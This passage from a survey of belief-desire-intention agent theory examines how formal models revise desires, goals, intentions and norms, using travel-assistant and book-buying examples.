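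The paper also shows that if an agent adds a desire and then removes it, its benefit returns to exactly what it was before. The traveller could gain 1,050 in benefit by acquiring the desire for a meeting, then lose the same amount by giving it up, and neither change would count as a mistake under the formula.

Grant and colleagues give two reasons for an operation that adds a desire. A company may announce new strategic priorities that its staff have to adopt, and the person giving the order may have information that the agent lacks. The second is a good reason to obey, but it doesn't justify the operation. Suppose the boss knows that the customer will pay for the whole trip if they meet. The boss could tell the traveller, who would then see that the call is worthwhile because his costs are lower. His desires wouldn't have to change. The operation is needed only when no such information is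 available or nobody passes it on.

Grant and colleagues' taxi example shows the same difference on a smaller scale. If the boss tells the traveller that a deal has cut the taxi fare to 10, the traveller updates his costs, takes the taxi, and has a benefit of 570. If the boss only orders him to take the taxi, another operation sets its cost to zero, which gives him a higher calculated benefit of 580. Grant and colleagues suggest that the company might be paying, in which case his true cost would also be zero, but the operation does not check whether the company is paying.

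### The colleague who has left London

Grant and colleagues introduce the Paris example with a different phone call, in which the colleague says she is no longer in London. They consider it reasonable for the traveller to drop the belief that she is in London, the desire to go there, and the intentions to fly and to eat at the airport. He is still hungry, so he decides to eat at home.

In that story a fact removes a desire, but the paper's postulates don't allow this. Adding or removing a belief leaves the desires unchanged. The paper later uses the same call to illustrate a separate operation, removing a desire, which leaves beliefs unchanged. The traveller "would like to remove his desire", and somebody applies the operation for him, but nothing in the formal system connects the call to the removal.

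Applying the postulates literally gives a strange result. After the traveller adds the belief that his colleague has left, he still desires to be in London, still values being there at 1,000, and still believes that the flight will get him there. His old plan therefore still has a benefit of 510, so he flies to London even though he believes that the colleague he meant to visit has left.

The simplest repair is to change the list of desires. He wanted to see his colleague, and being in London was a way of doing so. Suppose D contains "see my colleague", worth 1,000, and B contains "if she is in London and I am too, I will see her". While he believes she is there, flying satisfies the desire. After her call he no longer believes this, so flying would cost 500 and achieve nothing he wants. He stays in Paris, though his desires are the same as before the call. The restaurant invitation works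 the same way, with a belief that linked being in London to having a good meal.

On this reading, the postulates are right and the example misclassifies an instrumental want. The other possible repair is to let beliefs add and remove desires directly. Grant and colleagues do not argue against that. They explain that a change of belief can affect only intentions in their model because they kept desires and values, like recipes for action, separate from beliefs to simplify the presentation. Their postulates describe what follows if a modeller has already decided to separate beliefs from desires, so they are poor evidence that facts can't change desires.

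The same problem occurs elsewhere in the paper, when the traveller looks at his calendar, realises that tomorrow is his son's birthday, and adopts a desire to have a present for him. The fact comes first in the story, but the formal operation adds the desire without reference to any belief. Leask's doctoral thesis, *GROVE*, which builds partly on Grant and colleagues' work, describes a Mars rover that sees an interesting rock on its way to collect another and adopts a new desire to collect it. When the rock turns out to be the tip of a buried boulder, the rover must abandon its intention, and Leask adds that a sophisticated rover might abandon the desire too. The first repair works for both cases, because a father who wants his son to have presents on his birthdays, or a rover that wants interesting rocks, needs only a new belief to start pursuing a particular present or rock.

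Leask also addressed the practical difficulty of checking that an agent's intentions are the best available. This problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. One version of GROVE samples possible ways of carrying out the agent's plans instead of considering all of them.

### When desires combine by "or"

The value function records what desires are worth, but Grant and colleagues say little about which desires follow from others. Dubois, Lorini and Prade, in *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change* (2016), argue that desires differ most from beliefs in what follows from them. They use "desire" to mean finding something satisfactory or having a taste for it, before any decision to pursue it. Desiring φ means being satisfied with every situation in which φ is true.

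If someone would be satisfied by a cup of coffee or a cup of tea, then coffee would satisfy them. So the desire for "coffee or tea" implies the desire for coffee. With beliefs the implication goes the other way. Believing that there is coffee commits a person to believing that there is coffee or tea, but a person who believes only that there is one or the other can't conclude that there is coffee. The differences go further:

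| | Beliefs | Desires |
|---|---|---|
| Having both φ and ψ amounts to having | "φ and ψ" | "φ or ψ" |
| Each addition | Rules out possible situations | Makes more situations satisfactory |
| The state to avoid | A contradiction, which leaves no situation possible | Desiring everything, which makes every situation satisfactory |
| Strength of the combination | "φ and ψ" is as strong as the weaker belief | "φ or ψ" is as strong as the weaker desire |

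This avoids the problem that Dignum and colleagues found in the standard logic, which merges two desires into a desire for both at once. Dubois and colleagues take two desires together to mean only that either outcome would be satisfactory. The travel assistant can therefore desire a train journey and a flight without conflict, although nobody can take both at the same time. A problem arises only when its desires cover every possibility, such as sitting by the window and not sitting by the window. Any seat would then be satisfactory, so its desires would not help it choose.

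Dubois and colleagues' postulates for revising desires mirror the AGM postulates for revising beliefs. The agent always accepts the new desire. If the old and new desires together do not cover every possibility, the agent keeps all the old ones. Otherwise it must drop some of them, and it chooses which using an ordering by strength that Dubois and colleagues call *hedonic entrenchment*.

Suppose a traveller desires a window seat with strength 0.8 and a quiet carriage with strength 0.5, and then acquires a desire of strength 1 not to sit by the window. Every seat is now satisfactory to some degree, and window seats are the least satisfactory, at 0.8. The rule keeps only the old desires that are stronger than this minimum, so the desire for a window seat is dropped. The desire for a quiet carriage is dropped too, although it has nothing to do with windows, because 0.5 is below the cut-off.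 If the two strengths were swapped, the minimum would be 0.5, for a window seat in a noisy carriage, and the desire for quiet would survive. The corresponding rule for revising beliefs of different strengths has the same flaw.

If every desire is read as a taste, so that to desire φ is to find every φ-situation satisfactory, then someone who likes cheese and likes wine must like having both at least as much as having either. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge the exception of a corked bottle, which would spoil the cheese, and leave such cases to another theory. The assistant's wish for a low fare raises a similar problem, because read literally it makes every cheap journey satisfactory, including one that arrives after the talk.

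In their account, an agent revises a desire only because it has taken on a new one that does not fit with the others, not because it has learned something about the world. Their example is a person who goes to a restaurant for sushi, learns that the fish may not be fresh, and orders something else. The person's intention has changed, but they still like sushi.

Beliefs can play a role in how a new desire arises. Dubois and colleagues note that thirst can activate a desire for water, and that the belief that it is sunny can activate a desire for a walk. For an artificial agent, they say the system's designer should specify the conditions that activate a desire. Their example is a robot that looks after an old person and acquires the desire to give a medicine every day at four o'clock. The postulates apply only after the new desire has arisen.

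They also hold that a system is autonomous to the extent that it has a mechanism for generating its own desires. The robot has such a mechanism and acquires a desire every afternoon, but its designer chose the medicine and the hour. The robot has no process that could lead it to conclude that the medicine is a bad idea.

The success postulate also lacks the justification for desires that it has for beliefs. For beliefs, it rests on the assumption that the new sentence is correct information, and if that assumption is false, some fact makes it false. A desire is not supposed to fit the world, so there is no similar fact for a new desire, and the postulate requires the agent to accept it without giving a reason. Dubois and colleagues worry that success may be too strong for desires, but their concern is with the strength at which the new desire enters. Their weaker version still requires the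 desire to enter, though it can do so at the lowest strength above zero.

Goals can be expected to behave more like beliefs than desires do. Having the goal of φ and the goal of ψ should be the same as having the goal of "φ and ψ", so the ordinary AGM pattern fits goals better than it fits desires. For example, an assistant with the goals of reaching Vienna and spending under €100 has to do both.

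### A ranked list of desires

*A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) keeps desires and goals in one theory and connects them by a procedure. The agent has a list of "prioritized goals" in strict order of importance. These may conflict or be impossible, so they are really desires. The agent uses this list and its knowledge to work out its "chosen goals", which must be consistent and achievable. It starts with all the futures that its knowledge leaves open and goes down the list. For each item, it keeps only the futures that satisfy that item, or skips the item if none would be left.

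One example is an agent who wants, in order of priority, to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy. She knows that a PhD is incompatible with being rich and with being happy. At first she chooses to be rich, skips the PhD, and chooses to be happy. Then she goes bankrupt. Being rich is no longer possible, so she skips it and chooses the PhD, which means she has to skip being happy.

The bankruptcy has reversed what the agent pursues without changing her list of goals. She always ranked learning above happiness, though an observer who saw only her behaviour might think that bankruptcy had taught her to. Khan and Lespérance deliberately keep skipped goals on the list so that the agent can return to them when circumstances allow. They admit that this makes her less steadfast than Bratman's theory requires, since she gives up on happiness although it is still possible and she never decided to drop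 it.

Only two special actions change the list itself. *Adopt(φ, n)* inserts φ at rank *n* and moves every item at or below that rank down by one. *Drop(φ)* removes φ from the list. An adopted desire becomes a chosen goal if it is compatible with the goals already chosen at higher ranks, so a desire inserted at the top displaces every chosen goal that conflicts with it. Like an `achieve` message in Jason, *Adopt* includes no reason for the change. The rank serves the same purpose as the list of numbers in Grant and colleagues' work, and it also has to come from outside.

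Khan and Lespérance knew of only one earlier set of postulates for goal change, by da Costa Pereira and colleagues. In that theory, a desire disappears when no rule linking it to the agent's current beliefs still supports it, so learning a fact can remove a desire directly. The postulates, however, govern which desires the agent pursues as goals. A new desire becomes a goal if it is compatible with the agent's current goals. If it conflicts with some of them, it replaces those goals only if the agent likes it at least as much as each of them. The agent must therefore already have preferences that cover the new desire.

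### Beliefs before intentions

Some theories leave out desires. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes how an agent that receives both facts and instructions revises its beliefs and intentions together. The agent first revises its beliefs by AGM-style postulates, without considering its intentions. It then adjusts its intentions until it considers it possible to carry them all out. A new intention takes precedence over old ones if it is feasible, and the agent discards no more of the old ones than it has to. If a household robot intends to buy food in the morning, has money for only one purchase, and is then instructed to buy cleaning equipment in the afternoon, it adopts the new intention and drops the intention to buy food.

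Beliefs go first to rule out wishful thinking. The instruction to buy cleaning equipment can't lead the robot to believe that it has more money. It can still form beliefs that depend on its plans, such as that there will be a mop in the house this evening, but it keeps these separate from its other beliefs. Grant and colleagues are more permissive. When the traveller's wife tells him to buy their son a present at the airport, he comes to believe that he can, and if he thought he already had a present, he stops thinking so. They justify this on the grounds that she probably knows better. This is a reasonable way to treat testimony, but it allows an order to change beliefs even when the person giving it knows nothing. Under van Zee and colleagues' rules, she would have to tell him that there is a gift shop and ask him to buy something there, and her statement about the shop would be open to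 correction in a way that the request is not.

### Preferences written as sentences

AGM can also be applied to wants almost unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes models of preference change, by Hansson (1995), Lang and van der Torre (2008) and Grüne-Yanoff and Hansson (2009), that replace sentences about the world with sentences of the form "*x* is at least as good as *y*". An agent adopts a new preference by revising its set of such sentences, though AGM seems to need some modification for this.

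The example of the timetable then has a close parallel. Suppose the assistant's record of the customer's preferences contains these three sentences:

- The coach is better than the train.
- The train is better than the flight.
- If the coach is better than the train and the train is better than the flight, the coach is better than the flight.

The customer now says that the flight is better than the coach. The record implies the opposite, so at least one of the three sentences must be removed. Most people would keep the third, which only rules out circular preferences. They would then have to remove one of the first two, and as with the timetable, logic does not determine which.

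Anyone can point out such a contradiction to the customer, and it is a real argument for changing a preference, whatever the facts about coaches or planes. But it is an equally good argument for giving up any of the clashing preferences, including the one just announced. The assistant could break the tie over the night train announcement by sending someone to the platform on Wednesday evening. The customer can try both the coach and the flight, but if that only brings out facts about legroom and delays, it does not settle how much those facts should count.

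## How a changed belief changes goals and intentions

Most of what a BDI agent pursues is instrumental, so new information can lead it to replace most of its goals and intentions while its final goals stay the same. For example, facts about legroom can change which ticket the travel assistant tries to buy, but they don't determine how much legroom should matter.

### Goals held for a reason

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, define a *persistent goal*, which an agent keeps until it learns something that entitles it to stop. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, restate the definition with small changes:

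PGOAL(p) = BEL(¬p) ∧ GOAL(◇p) ∧ UNTIL(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), GOAL(◇p))

Here ◇p means that p is true now or at some later time, □¬p means that p will never be true, and UNTIL(a, b) means that b stays true until a becomes true. So the agent believes that p is false, wants it to become true, and goes on wanting this until it believes either that p is true or that it never will be. The relativised form adds a reason, q:

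PGOAL(p, q) = BEL(¬p) ∧ GOAL(◇p) ∧ UNTIL(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p) ∨ BEL(¬q), GOAL(◇p))

An agent with a relativised goal may also give it up when it believes that q is false.

The two forms describe the two assistants that both look for the cheapest fare. For the first, q is that the customer needs to save money on the trip, so it can stop searching if it learns that the employer is paying. The second has no q and can stop only when it has bought a cheap ticket or believes that it never will. Someone can therefore persuade the first assistant to drop its goal without discussing whether cheap tickets are worth wanting.

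The third clause requires the agent to believe that q is false. If a colleague only casts doubt on the customer's need to save, so that the assistant no longer believes in it but doesn't disbelieve it either, the goal persists. In AGM's terms, the colleague has to get the assistant to revise its beliefs by ¬q, because a contraction that removes q is not enough.

An agent that comes to believe q is false is also released from its commitment, but it does not have to drop the goal. When an agent believes that p will never be true, it must drop the goal, because a separate assumption requires its goals to be consistent with its beliefs. No such assumption covers q. An assistant that kept looking for cheap tickets out of habit, after learning that the employer was paying, would still satisfy the definition.

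The reason for a goal can be another goal. For example, the assistant wants a berth because it wants the train, and it wants the train because it wants the customer to get to Vienna. If a friend drives the customer there, the assistant can give up the train and then the berth. Refuting a reason only lets the assistant drop goals further down the chain. In Levesque and colleagues' example of a chain, the top goal has no reason q, so nobody can remove it this way.

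An agent's reason for a goal can also be a belief about what another agent intends. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) describes intentions that one agent holds relative to such beliefs. If the assistant wants the customer to be in Vienna only because it believes that the customer intends to go, the customer can end that goal just by saying that they have changed their mind.

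When agents work together, a belief that ends one goal can create another. Levesque and colleagues describe a driver who leads a second driver home until the second knows the way. Once the second driver recognises the road, they no longer need to follow, but turning off without a signal would leave the first driver unsure what had happened. Under Levesque and colleagues' definition of joint commitment, a member who privately learns that the shared goal has succeeded or become impossible acquires a new goal of making this known to the other. The second driver acquires this goal on recognising the road, but only because of an earlier commitment to the convoy.

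The definition puts no limits on q, so a goal that an agent keeps only as long as it believes that today is Tuesday counts as a relativised goal. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in the course slides *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, call q an "unspecified side condition" and propose a theory that does without it. In their theory, an agent prefers some of the futures that it believes possible. As long as events fit at least one preferred future, the agent keeps each goal until it believes that it has achieved that goal. If something happens that is not part of any preferred future, the agent revises its goals. For example, if the assistant thought a rail strike possible but preferred only futures without one, a strike would make it revise its goals. If it had thought a strike impossible, it would have to revise its beliefs too. The theory removes the need to list reasons in advance, but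 it doesn't determine what the new goals should be.

### Three kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff apply similar rules to intentions. Suppose the assistant intends the customer to be in Vienna on Friday morning, and call this outcome φ. In the table, *I* stands for INTEND(inevitable ◇φ), the intention that φ comes true on every branch of the future. *Optional* means "on at least one branch", and U means "until".

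On Wednesday afternoon, the organisers announce that the talk has moved online. The trains are still running.

| Commitment strategy | Axiom | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | *I* → inevitable(*I* U BEL(φ)) | Keeps the intention |
| Single-minded | *I* → inevitable(*I* U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ))) | Keeps the intention, since the customer can still get to Vienna |
| Open-minded | *I* → inevitable(*I* U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ))) | Keeps the intention only if it still has the goal |

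The blind and single-minded agents both still send the customer to Vienna, where the customer would watch the talk online. The open-minded agent might not, but the axiom doesn't determine whether it still has the goal. Rao and Georgeff's logic requires the agent to believe that its goals are achievable, and this one still qualifies because, in every world the agent now believes possible, the talk is online but some branches lead to Vienna. The agent could prune its worlds to those branches or to the ones on which the customer stays at home, and either choice satisfies all the axioms.

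The open-minded rule describes what happens to an intention after an agent drops a goal, but it does not explain why the agent dropped the goal. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that they deal only with how agents maintain intentions, and they leave forming and reconsidering them to later work. They also suggest a mixed strategy, in which an agent is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. Such an agent can change its ends, but the logic again provides no reason for it to do so.

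Rao and Georgeff equate Cohen and Levesque's relativised commitment with open-mindedness, plus an assumption that the agent's beliefs are true. The match is loose. A relativised goal ends when the agent comes to believe that q, the condition the goal depends on, is false, so anyone who knows what q is can try to persuade the agent that it is false. An open-minded intention ends when the agent no longer has the goal, which gives someone trying to change the agent's mind no particular belief to refute. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, describe the open-minded agent as one that drops a goal "if its motivation is no longer valid". That is a sensible way to build an agent, but they added the motivation, which the axiom for open-minded commitment doesn't mention.

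Suppose that snow may have closed every route to Vienna. The single-minded agent can drop its intention as soon as it stops believing that a route is open, so a credible rumour is enough. To drop the goal, an agent with Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal would need to believe that the customer will never get there.

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, a blind agent can't come to believe that success is impossible, however good the evidence. It must keep its intention until it believes that it has succeeded, and an agent can intend only what it believes possible. The usual description of a blind agent, as one that keeps trying after it knows that it can't succeed, therefore doesn't fit this logic. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. From this they prove that a blind agent will always end up believing that it has succeeded, whether or not it acts on its intention.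 The assistant would eventually have to believe that the customer is in Vienna, even if the customer never left Brussels.

*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) reports a similar problem that Munindar Singh found in Cohen and Levesque's theory. Singh imagines having a persistent goal that the German politician Helmut Kohl is on top of Mount Everest. If Singh never believes this is impossible and never wrongly believes it has happened, the theory implies that Kohl will get there, even if neither of them tries. The proof assumes that Singh can drop the goal only if he believes it has been achieved or is impossible. Adding a reason q for the goal would block the proof, because Singh could then also drop the goal on learning that q was false.

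Depending on the programming language, an agent may abandon a goal too soon or pursue it too long. In Sardina and Padgham's example, an agent goes to a shop for a can of soda to quench her thirst, but the soda has sold out. An AgentSpeak agent may give up on quenching her thirst because her current plan is blocked. A CANPLAN agent may wait indefinitely for a delivery. Sardina and Padgham's CANPLAN2, designed to improve on CANPLAN, lets her drop the goal of buying soda and buy a bottle of water, because she wanted the soda only to quench her thirst.

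### From desire to intention

The persistent goal can include only one reason, but an agent usually needs several beliefs before it acts on a desire. Castelfranchi and Paglieri (2007), in *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics*, analyse the role of each kind of belief. They treat an intention as a compound of goals and beliefs, whereas Bratman treats it as a separate state of mind. In slides with the same title, Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006) divide the process that leads from desire to action into four stages. At some stages the agent needs a certain belief to proceed, and at others a belief stops it.

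Suppose the customer wants to stay in Vienna after the talk to hear an opera. The table gives an example of each kind of belief and the effect of refuting it.

| Stage | Kind of belief | Example | Effect of refuting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Motivating | "*Don Giovanni* is on tonight" | The desire loses its support |
| Evaluation | Assessment | "The performance has sold out" | The desire becomes one the customer can pursue |
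| Deliberation | Cost | "The only seats left cost €200" | An objection to the opera disappears |
| Deliberation | Incompatibility | "It ends after the last train home" | The customer no longer has to choose between the opera and the train |
| Deliberation | Preference | "This is the last performance of the season" | The opera may lose out to dinner with colleagues |
| Checking | Precondition | "The box office is closed" | The customer can act now |
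| Checking | Means-end | "This website sells tickets" | The customer needs another way to get a ticket, but still wants to go |

An arguer can therefore create an intention as well as remove one. If the customer already wants to go to the opera but has given up because of the price, the arguer only has to point out that there are standing places for €15 and doesn't need to praise Mozart.

Paglieri and Castelfranchi define intending to bring about p as having chosen p and an action, and believing that the action is a means to p. Refuting that belief removes the intention but not the choice of p. If the website turns out to be a fraud, the customer no longer intends to hear the opera by buying a ticket there, but still has the goal of hearing it.

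They also divide motivating beliefs into two types. A *triggering* belief sets off a goal through an established association, as when seeing a poster makes the customer want to go. A *conditional* belief satisfies a condition built into the goal, such as wanting to hear an opera if it is by Mozart. In both cases, the link between the belief and the goal exists before the agent forms the belief.

Their general principle is that an agent can't activate, choose or pursue any goal without beliefs that support it. If so, every goal rests on some belief that an opponent could attack. They acknowledge, though, that emotional arousal might activate a goal without any belief, and that plain preferences might replace beliefs about a goal's value.

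The second doubt matters more for argument. In their account, a value belief is a belief about how much a goal is worth given the agent's current interests. An opponent can show the customer that an evening at the opera would serve those interests badly, for example because the customer always falls asleep in the second act. This assumes that the customer wants to stay awake. If the customer prefers opera to dinner without any belief about which is worth more, the opponent may have nothing to refute.

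### Desires with conditions

Sardina and Padgham's language has a library of rules that generate goals from beliefs. Under one rule, a cleaning robot considers adopting the goal of a clean room when it believes that the room is dirty and that it isn't busy. The robot gives up the goal if it comes to believe that it has other work.

"If it is sunny, want a walk" is a rule of the same kind. With this rule, a weather report can give the agent a desire or take it away, whereas in Grant and colleagues' postulates a new belief never alters a desire. The agent might even want the walk for its own sake, but the report doesn't change its existing disposition to want walks in the sun. Someone who wants to stop the agent from going out can argue that it is about to rain, but if it really is sunny, the rule has no other condition to dispute.

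Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi (2008), in *Goal Generation with Relevant and Trusted Beliefs*, extend such rules to beliefs that an agent only partly trusts. Each belief has a degree of trust between 0 and 1. When a source that the agent trusts to degree α reports on it, the degree changes as follows:

- If the source confirms the belief, new trust = old trust × (1 − α) + α.
- If the source denies it, new trust = old trust × (1 − α).

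Each desire has a threshold, and the agent ignores beliefs that fall below it. The desire is as strong as the weakest belief that counts towards it.

Suppose the agent trusts the belief that it is sunny to degree 0.5, and the threshold for wanting a walk is 0.6. A forecast that the agent trusts to degree 0.8 predicts sun, so its trust in that belief rises to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.9, and it wants a walk to degree 0.9. Then a neighbour whom the agent trusts to degree 0.5 reports rain. The agent's trust in the belief falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is below the threshold, so it no longer wants a walk at all.

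The order of the reports affects the result, because a report has more influence when it comes later. If the neighbour speaks first, the agent's trust falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then rises with the forecast to 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.85. The agent now wants a walk, although it has heard the same two reports from the same sources.

Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi also let some conditions matter more than others. In their main example, a surgeon follows the rule of wanting to operate if the patient is in danger of death and is not anaemic, a child, or allergic to the anaesthetic. The danger and the allergy matter equally, and more than the other conditions. The surgeon can see that the patient is in danger. A nurse, whom the surgeon trusts to degree 0.8, reports that the patient is allergic. If the surgeon's threshold is 1, the nurse's report doesn't count, and the surgeon's desire to operate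 has degree 1.

Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi defend this result on the grounds that the patient will die without the operation. But their definitions would give the same result if the surgeon were certain of the allergy. The definitions exclude any condition that the agent doesn't trust enough to be true, including one it knows to be false. As long as an equally important condition holds, the false one drops out of the calculation, which defeats the purpose of having a condition about allergies.

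They write that their rules "play the role of rational arguments", and they call the strength of a desire its degree of justification. But a rule can assign a strength without any conditions. If that strength is 1, the desire counts as fully justified although no belief supports it. In their theory, acquiring a new desire means adding an unconditional rule of this kind. Acquiring a new belief can activate or deactivate desires, but it leaves the set of rules unchanged.

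### Wishful thinking

In all of these theories, beliefs influence goals. It is usually a fault for goals to influence beliefs. If an agent believes that rain is coming and that rain will make it wet, it should conclude that it will get wet, however much it wants to stay dry.

But logic often doesn't determine which belief to give up, as with the cancelled night train, so goals could help decide. Even Gärdenfors's ranking of beliefs rests partly on their usefulness for planning, which may depend on what the agent is planning to do. Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009) argue in *The role of goals in belief selection* that an agent may use its goals to choose in such cases.

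They give the example of a politician who wants to win re-election. He believes that a liberal policy lowers unemployment, that more public spending also lowers it, and that lower unemployment will get him re-elected. Then someone he trusts convinces him that a liberal policy will not get him re-elected. He has to give up either his belief in the liberal policy or his belief that lower unemployment wins elections, and he has no evidence to favour one over the other. He would like it to be true that liberal policies lower unemployment, but Boella and colleagues reject this as a reason to keep believing it. They compare the results of each choice instead:

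| | If lower unemployment wins elections | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps believing that it does, and raises spending | He wins | He loses, having tried |
| He keeps his belief in the liberal policy, and does nothing | He loses | He loses |

The first row is never worse for winning re-election and is sometimes better, so they conclude that he should keep the belief about elections and give up the one about liberal policy.

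The argument depends on his belief having no effect on the facts. Boella and colleagues compare this argument with a fallacious one for disarmament. If there is going to be a nuclear war, weapons won't save anyone, and if there isn't, they are a waste of money, so a country should disarm either way. This ignores that disarming could make war more or less likely. Believing that unemployment decides elections probably doesn't make it true. But a politician's belief that he will win might well affect the result, and then the table couldn't be used to decide whether he should hold that belief.

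Boella and colleagues reach the opposite verdict when they formalise the example. They define wishful thinking as choosing the set of beliefs with the best possible outcome, and Wald's criterion as choosing the set with the least bad worst outcome. By their calculation, the wishful thinker keeps the belief about elections, which is what they had recommended a few pages earlier. Under Wald's criterion, the politician keeps his belief in the liberal policy. But losing is the worst outcome for both sets of beliefs, and their definition of preference counts only what he achieves, so the criterion should produce a tie, which they break in favour of not having tried.

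The confusion arises because "wishful thinking" here can mean either believing something because one would like it to be true or choosing beliefs for the opportunities they open up. The informal argument is rightly against the first but in favor of the second.

A simpler option is for the politician to remain undecided about what wins elections and raise spending anyway, because it might work and he has no better plan. Boella and colleagues rule this out by requiring the agent to settle on one set of beliefs, because working with several at once takes too much computation. Their argument for letting goals select beliefs therefore depends on the agent having limited resources. Even for such agents, the approach has a drawback, because the politician will later use the belief he selected about elections for other purposes, such as advising a colleague, with nothing to mark it as one he chose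 for convenience.

If goals can influence beliefs, it also becomes harder to remove a goal by refuting the reason for it. Suppose the first travel assistant looks for cheap fares because it believes that the customer needs to save money. It also believes that people who need to save money don't travel first class. When it learns that the customer has booked a first-class ticket to Rome, it has to give up one of these beliefs. If it gives up the belief that the customer needs to save money, it can stop looking for cheap fares. An assistant that favours beliefs that justify its current goals would instead decide that some people who need to save money travel first class, and it would keep looking for the cheapest ticket to Vienna.

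## Norms as a revisable influence on what an agent pursues

The employer's rule that staff travel by rail within Europe also affects which tickets the travel assistant looks for, although the rule is neither a fact about trains nor one of the assistant's desires. The employer can amend or withdraw the rule, and the assistant can learn of the change while it is running. If an influence on what an agent pursues can be revised in this way, the agent's aims might seem open to argument too.

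### Knowing a rule, accepting it and acting on it

The rail rule affects a booking only if the assistant believes the rule is in force, accepts it as a standard for its own conduct, and is motivated by it enough to sometimes book a train when it would otherwise have booked a flight. An agent can meet some of these conditions without the others. A visitor to a monastery may know that the monks must rise at four without accepting the rule for himself. A driver may accept the speed limit and still break it when she is late.

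EMIL-A, a BDI architecture for studying how norms emerge and spread, handles these conditions in separate modules. As *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes it, one module recognises norms, another adopts them and tracks how prominent each one is in the agent's group, and another decides whether to comply. (A fourth punishes other agents.)

Evidence bears most directly on the belief that a rule is in force. If a memo shows that the employer scrapped the rail rule in March, the assistant can revise its belief that the rule is in force like any other belief. Evidence bears on the assistant's acceptance of a rule only as far as that acceptance depends on beliefs. If the assistant accepts whatever rules the travel office issues, learning that a particular memo is a forgery gives it no reason to stop accepting the office's rules. The weight the assistant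 gives an accepted rule is more like the value of a desire, because no memo about the rule determines it.

Dignum and colleagues come close to treating a norm as a statement that can be true or false. They give every state of the world a "social worth", and they describe a norm as a statement that an action's benefits to the group outweigh the individual's loss. Their example is a day when families work on their children's school. Each family loses some time, the school gains the labour, and the community grows closer, which it might not do if everyone sent money instead. Someone could refute a norm of this kind by showing that the benefits are too small.

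Groups also enforce some rules that benefit nobody. *NormGym* (2026), a simulated world for testing whether a newcomer can learn a community's hidden norm, draws on earlier research into these "silly rules". For example, an employer might require staff to book all their travel on Tuesdays. If the rule is pointless, that is a good reason to abolish it, but it remains in force until the employer does so.

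Norms can also add goals. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, objects to treating norms only as a way of narrowing an agent's options, because they also lead people to intend things they had never considered. The rail rule mostly removes flights from the assistant's list, whereas a rule that staff must file a report after each trip would give the assistant something new to do.

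### Three bills and fifty dollars

In Dignum and colleagues' main example, a man asks his software agent to buy a book as cheaply as possible. The agent bids $35 for a copy on eBay and asks a broker, El Cheapo, to find one for under $30. Then the man says he needs the book by Monday, so the agent orders it from Amazon for $40. Immediately afterwards, the eBay bid wins and El Cheapo finds a copy for $28. The agent now owes $103 for three copies but has only $50 to spend.

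If the agent cancels the Amazon order, it has to pay a $10 fee. If it doesn't pay on eBay, the man's public reputation suffers. Letting El Cheapo down causes some hassle and a loss of reputation that nobody else will see.

| The agent pays | Total cost, with any fee | Other consequences | Favoured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | Public loss of reputation; hassle with El Cheapo | Penalties |
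| eBay | $45 | Hassle with El Cheapo | Norms |
| El Cheapo | $38 | Public loss of reputation | Desires |

The desire to spend as little as possible favours El Cheapo. Amazon is the only seller that charges for a broken commitment, so Dignum and colleagues judge that the penalties favour paying Amazon. The relevant norm is to keep all commitments if possible and otherwise put public ones first, which favours eBay.

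Each source of motivation gives the agent a preference ordering over possible outcomes. Desires rank outcomes by how many wants they satisfy, obligations by the punishment for breaking them, and norms by social worth. The agent has to combine the three orderings into one. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, originally about combining the preferences of different people, shows that no way of combining them can have every desirable property, one of which is that no single ordering always prevails.

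The simplest solution is to give up that property and always give one source priority in a conflict. Dignum and colleagues call an agent *dutiful* if obligations come first, *social* if norms do, and *hedonistic* if desires do. Given the same beliefs and three bills, the dutiful agent pays Amazon, the social agent pays eBay, and the hedonistic agent pays El Cheapo.

The agent could instead score everything on one scale, so that a strong desire can outweigh a small penalty. Dignum and colleagues object that the weights would then be the same in every situation, although $10 matters less to someone with a higher income. They suggest a majority rule, where the agent chooses any option that at least two of the three sources prefer. Here each source prefers a different option, so none has a majority and the agent still needs a fixed order.

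The deadlock could be broken if Amazon waived its fee. The heaviest remaining penalty would then be the public loss of reputation on eBay, so penalties and norms would both favour eBay, and the agent would choose it under the majority rule. In the paper's ending, Amazon does waive the fee, and the agent offers to pay on eBay. It then discovers that the seller misdescribed the book, which allows it to cancel the bid and buy from El Cheapo without violating a norm. The agent never has to decide whether norms matter more than money, because the new facts remove the conflict.

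### A fixed order of priority

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) proposes a design that builds a fixed order into the whole agent. Each of the agent's four components, beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires (BOID), is a set of rules of the form "if *a*, then *w*". The agent starts with its observations, which no rule can override, and adds conclusions to them. It can apply a rule if it has already concluded *a* and has not concluded the opposite of *w*, so a rule it applies early can block a later one.

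The agent applies its belief rules until none apply. Then it applies one rule from the next component and returns to its beliefs to work out the consequences. It continues through the components in order until no rule applies, then passes the result to a planner.

The letters of an agent's type give the order of priority among its beliefs (B), obligations (O), intentions (I) and desires (D). Of the 24 possible orders, Broersen and colleagues consider the six that put beliefs first, because the others allow wishful thinking. Among the six, an agent is *social* if obligations come before desires (BIOD, BOID and BODI) and *selfish* if desires come before obligations (BIDO, BDIO and BDOI).

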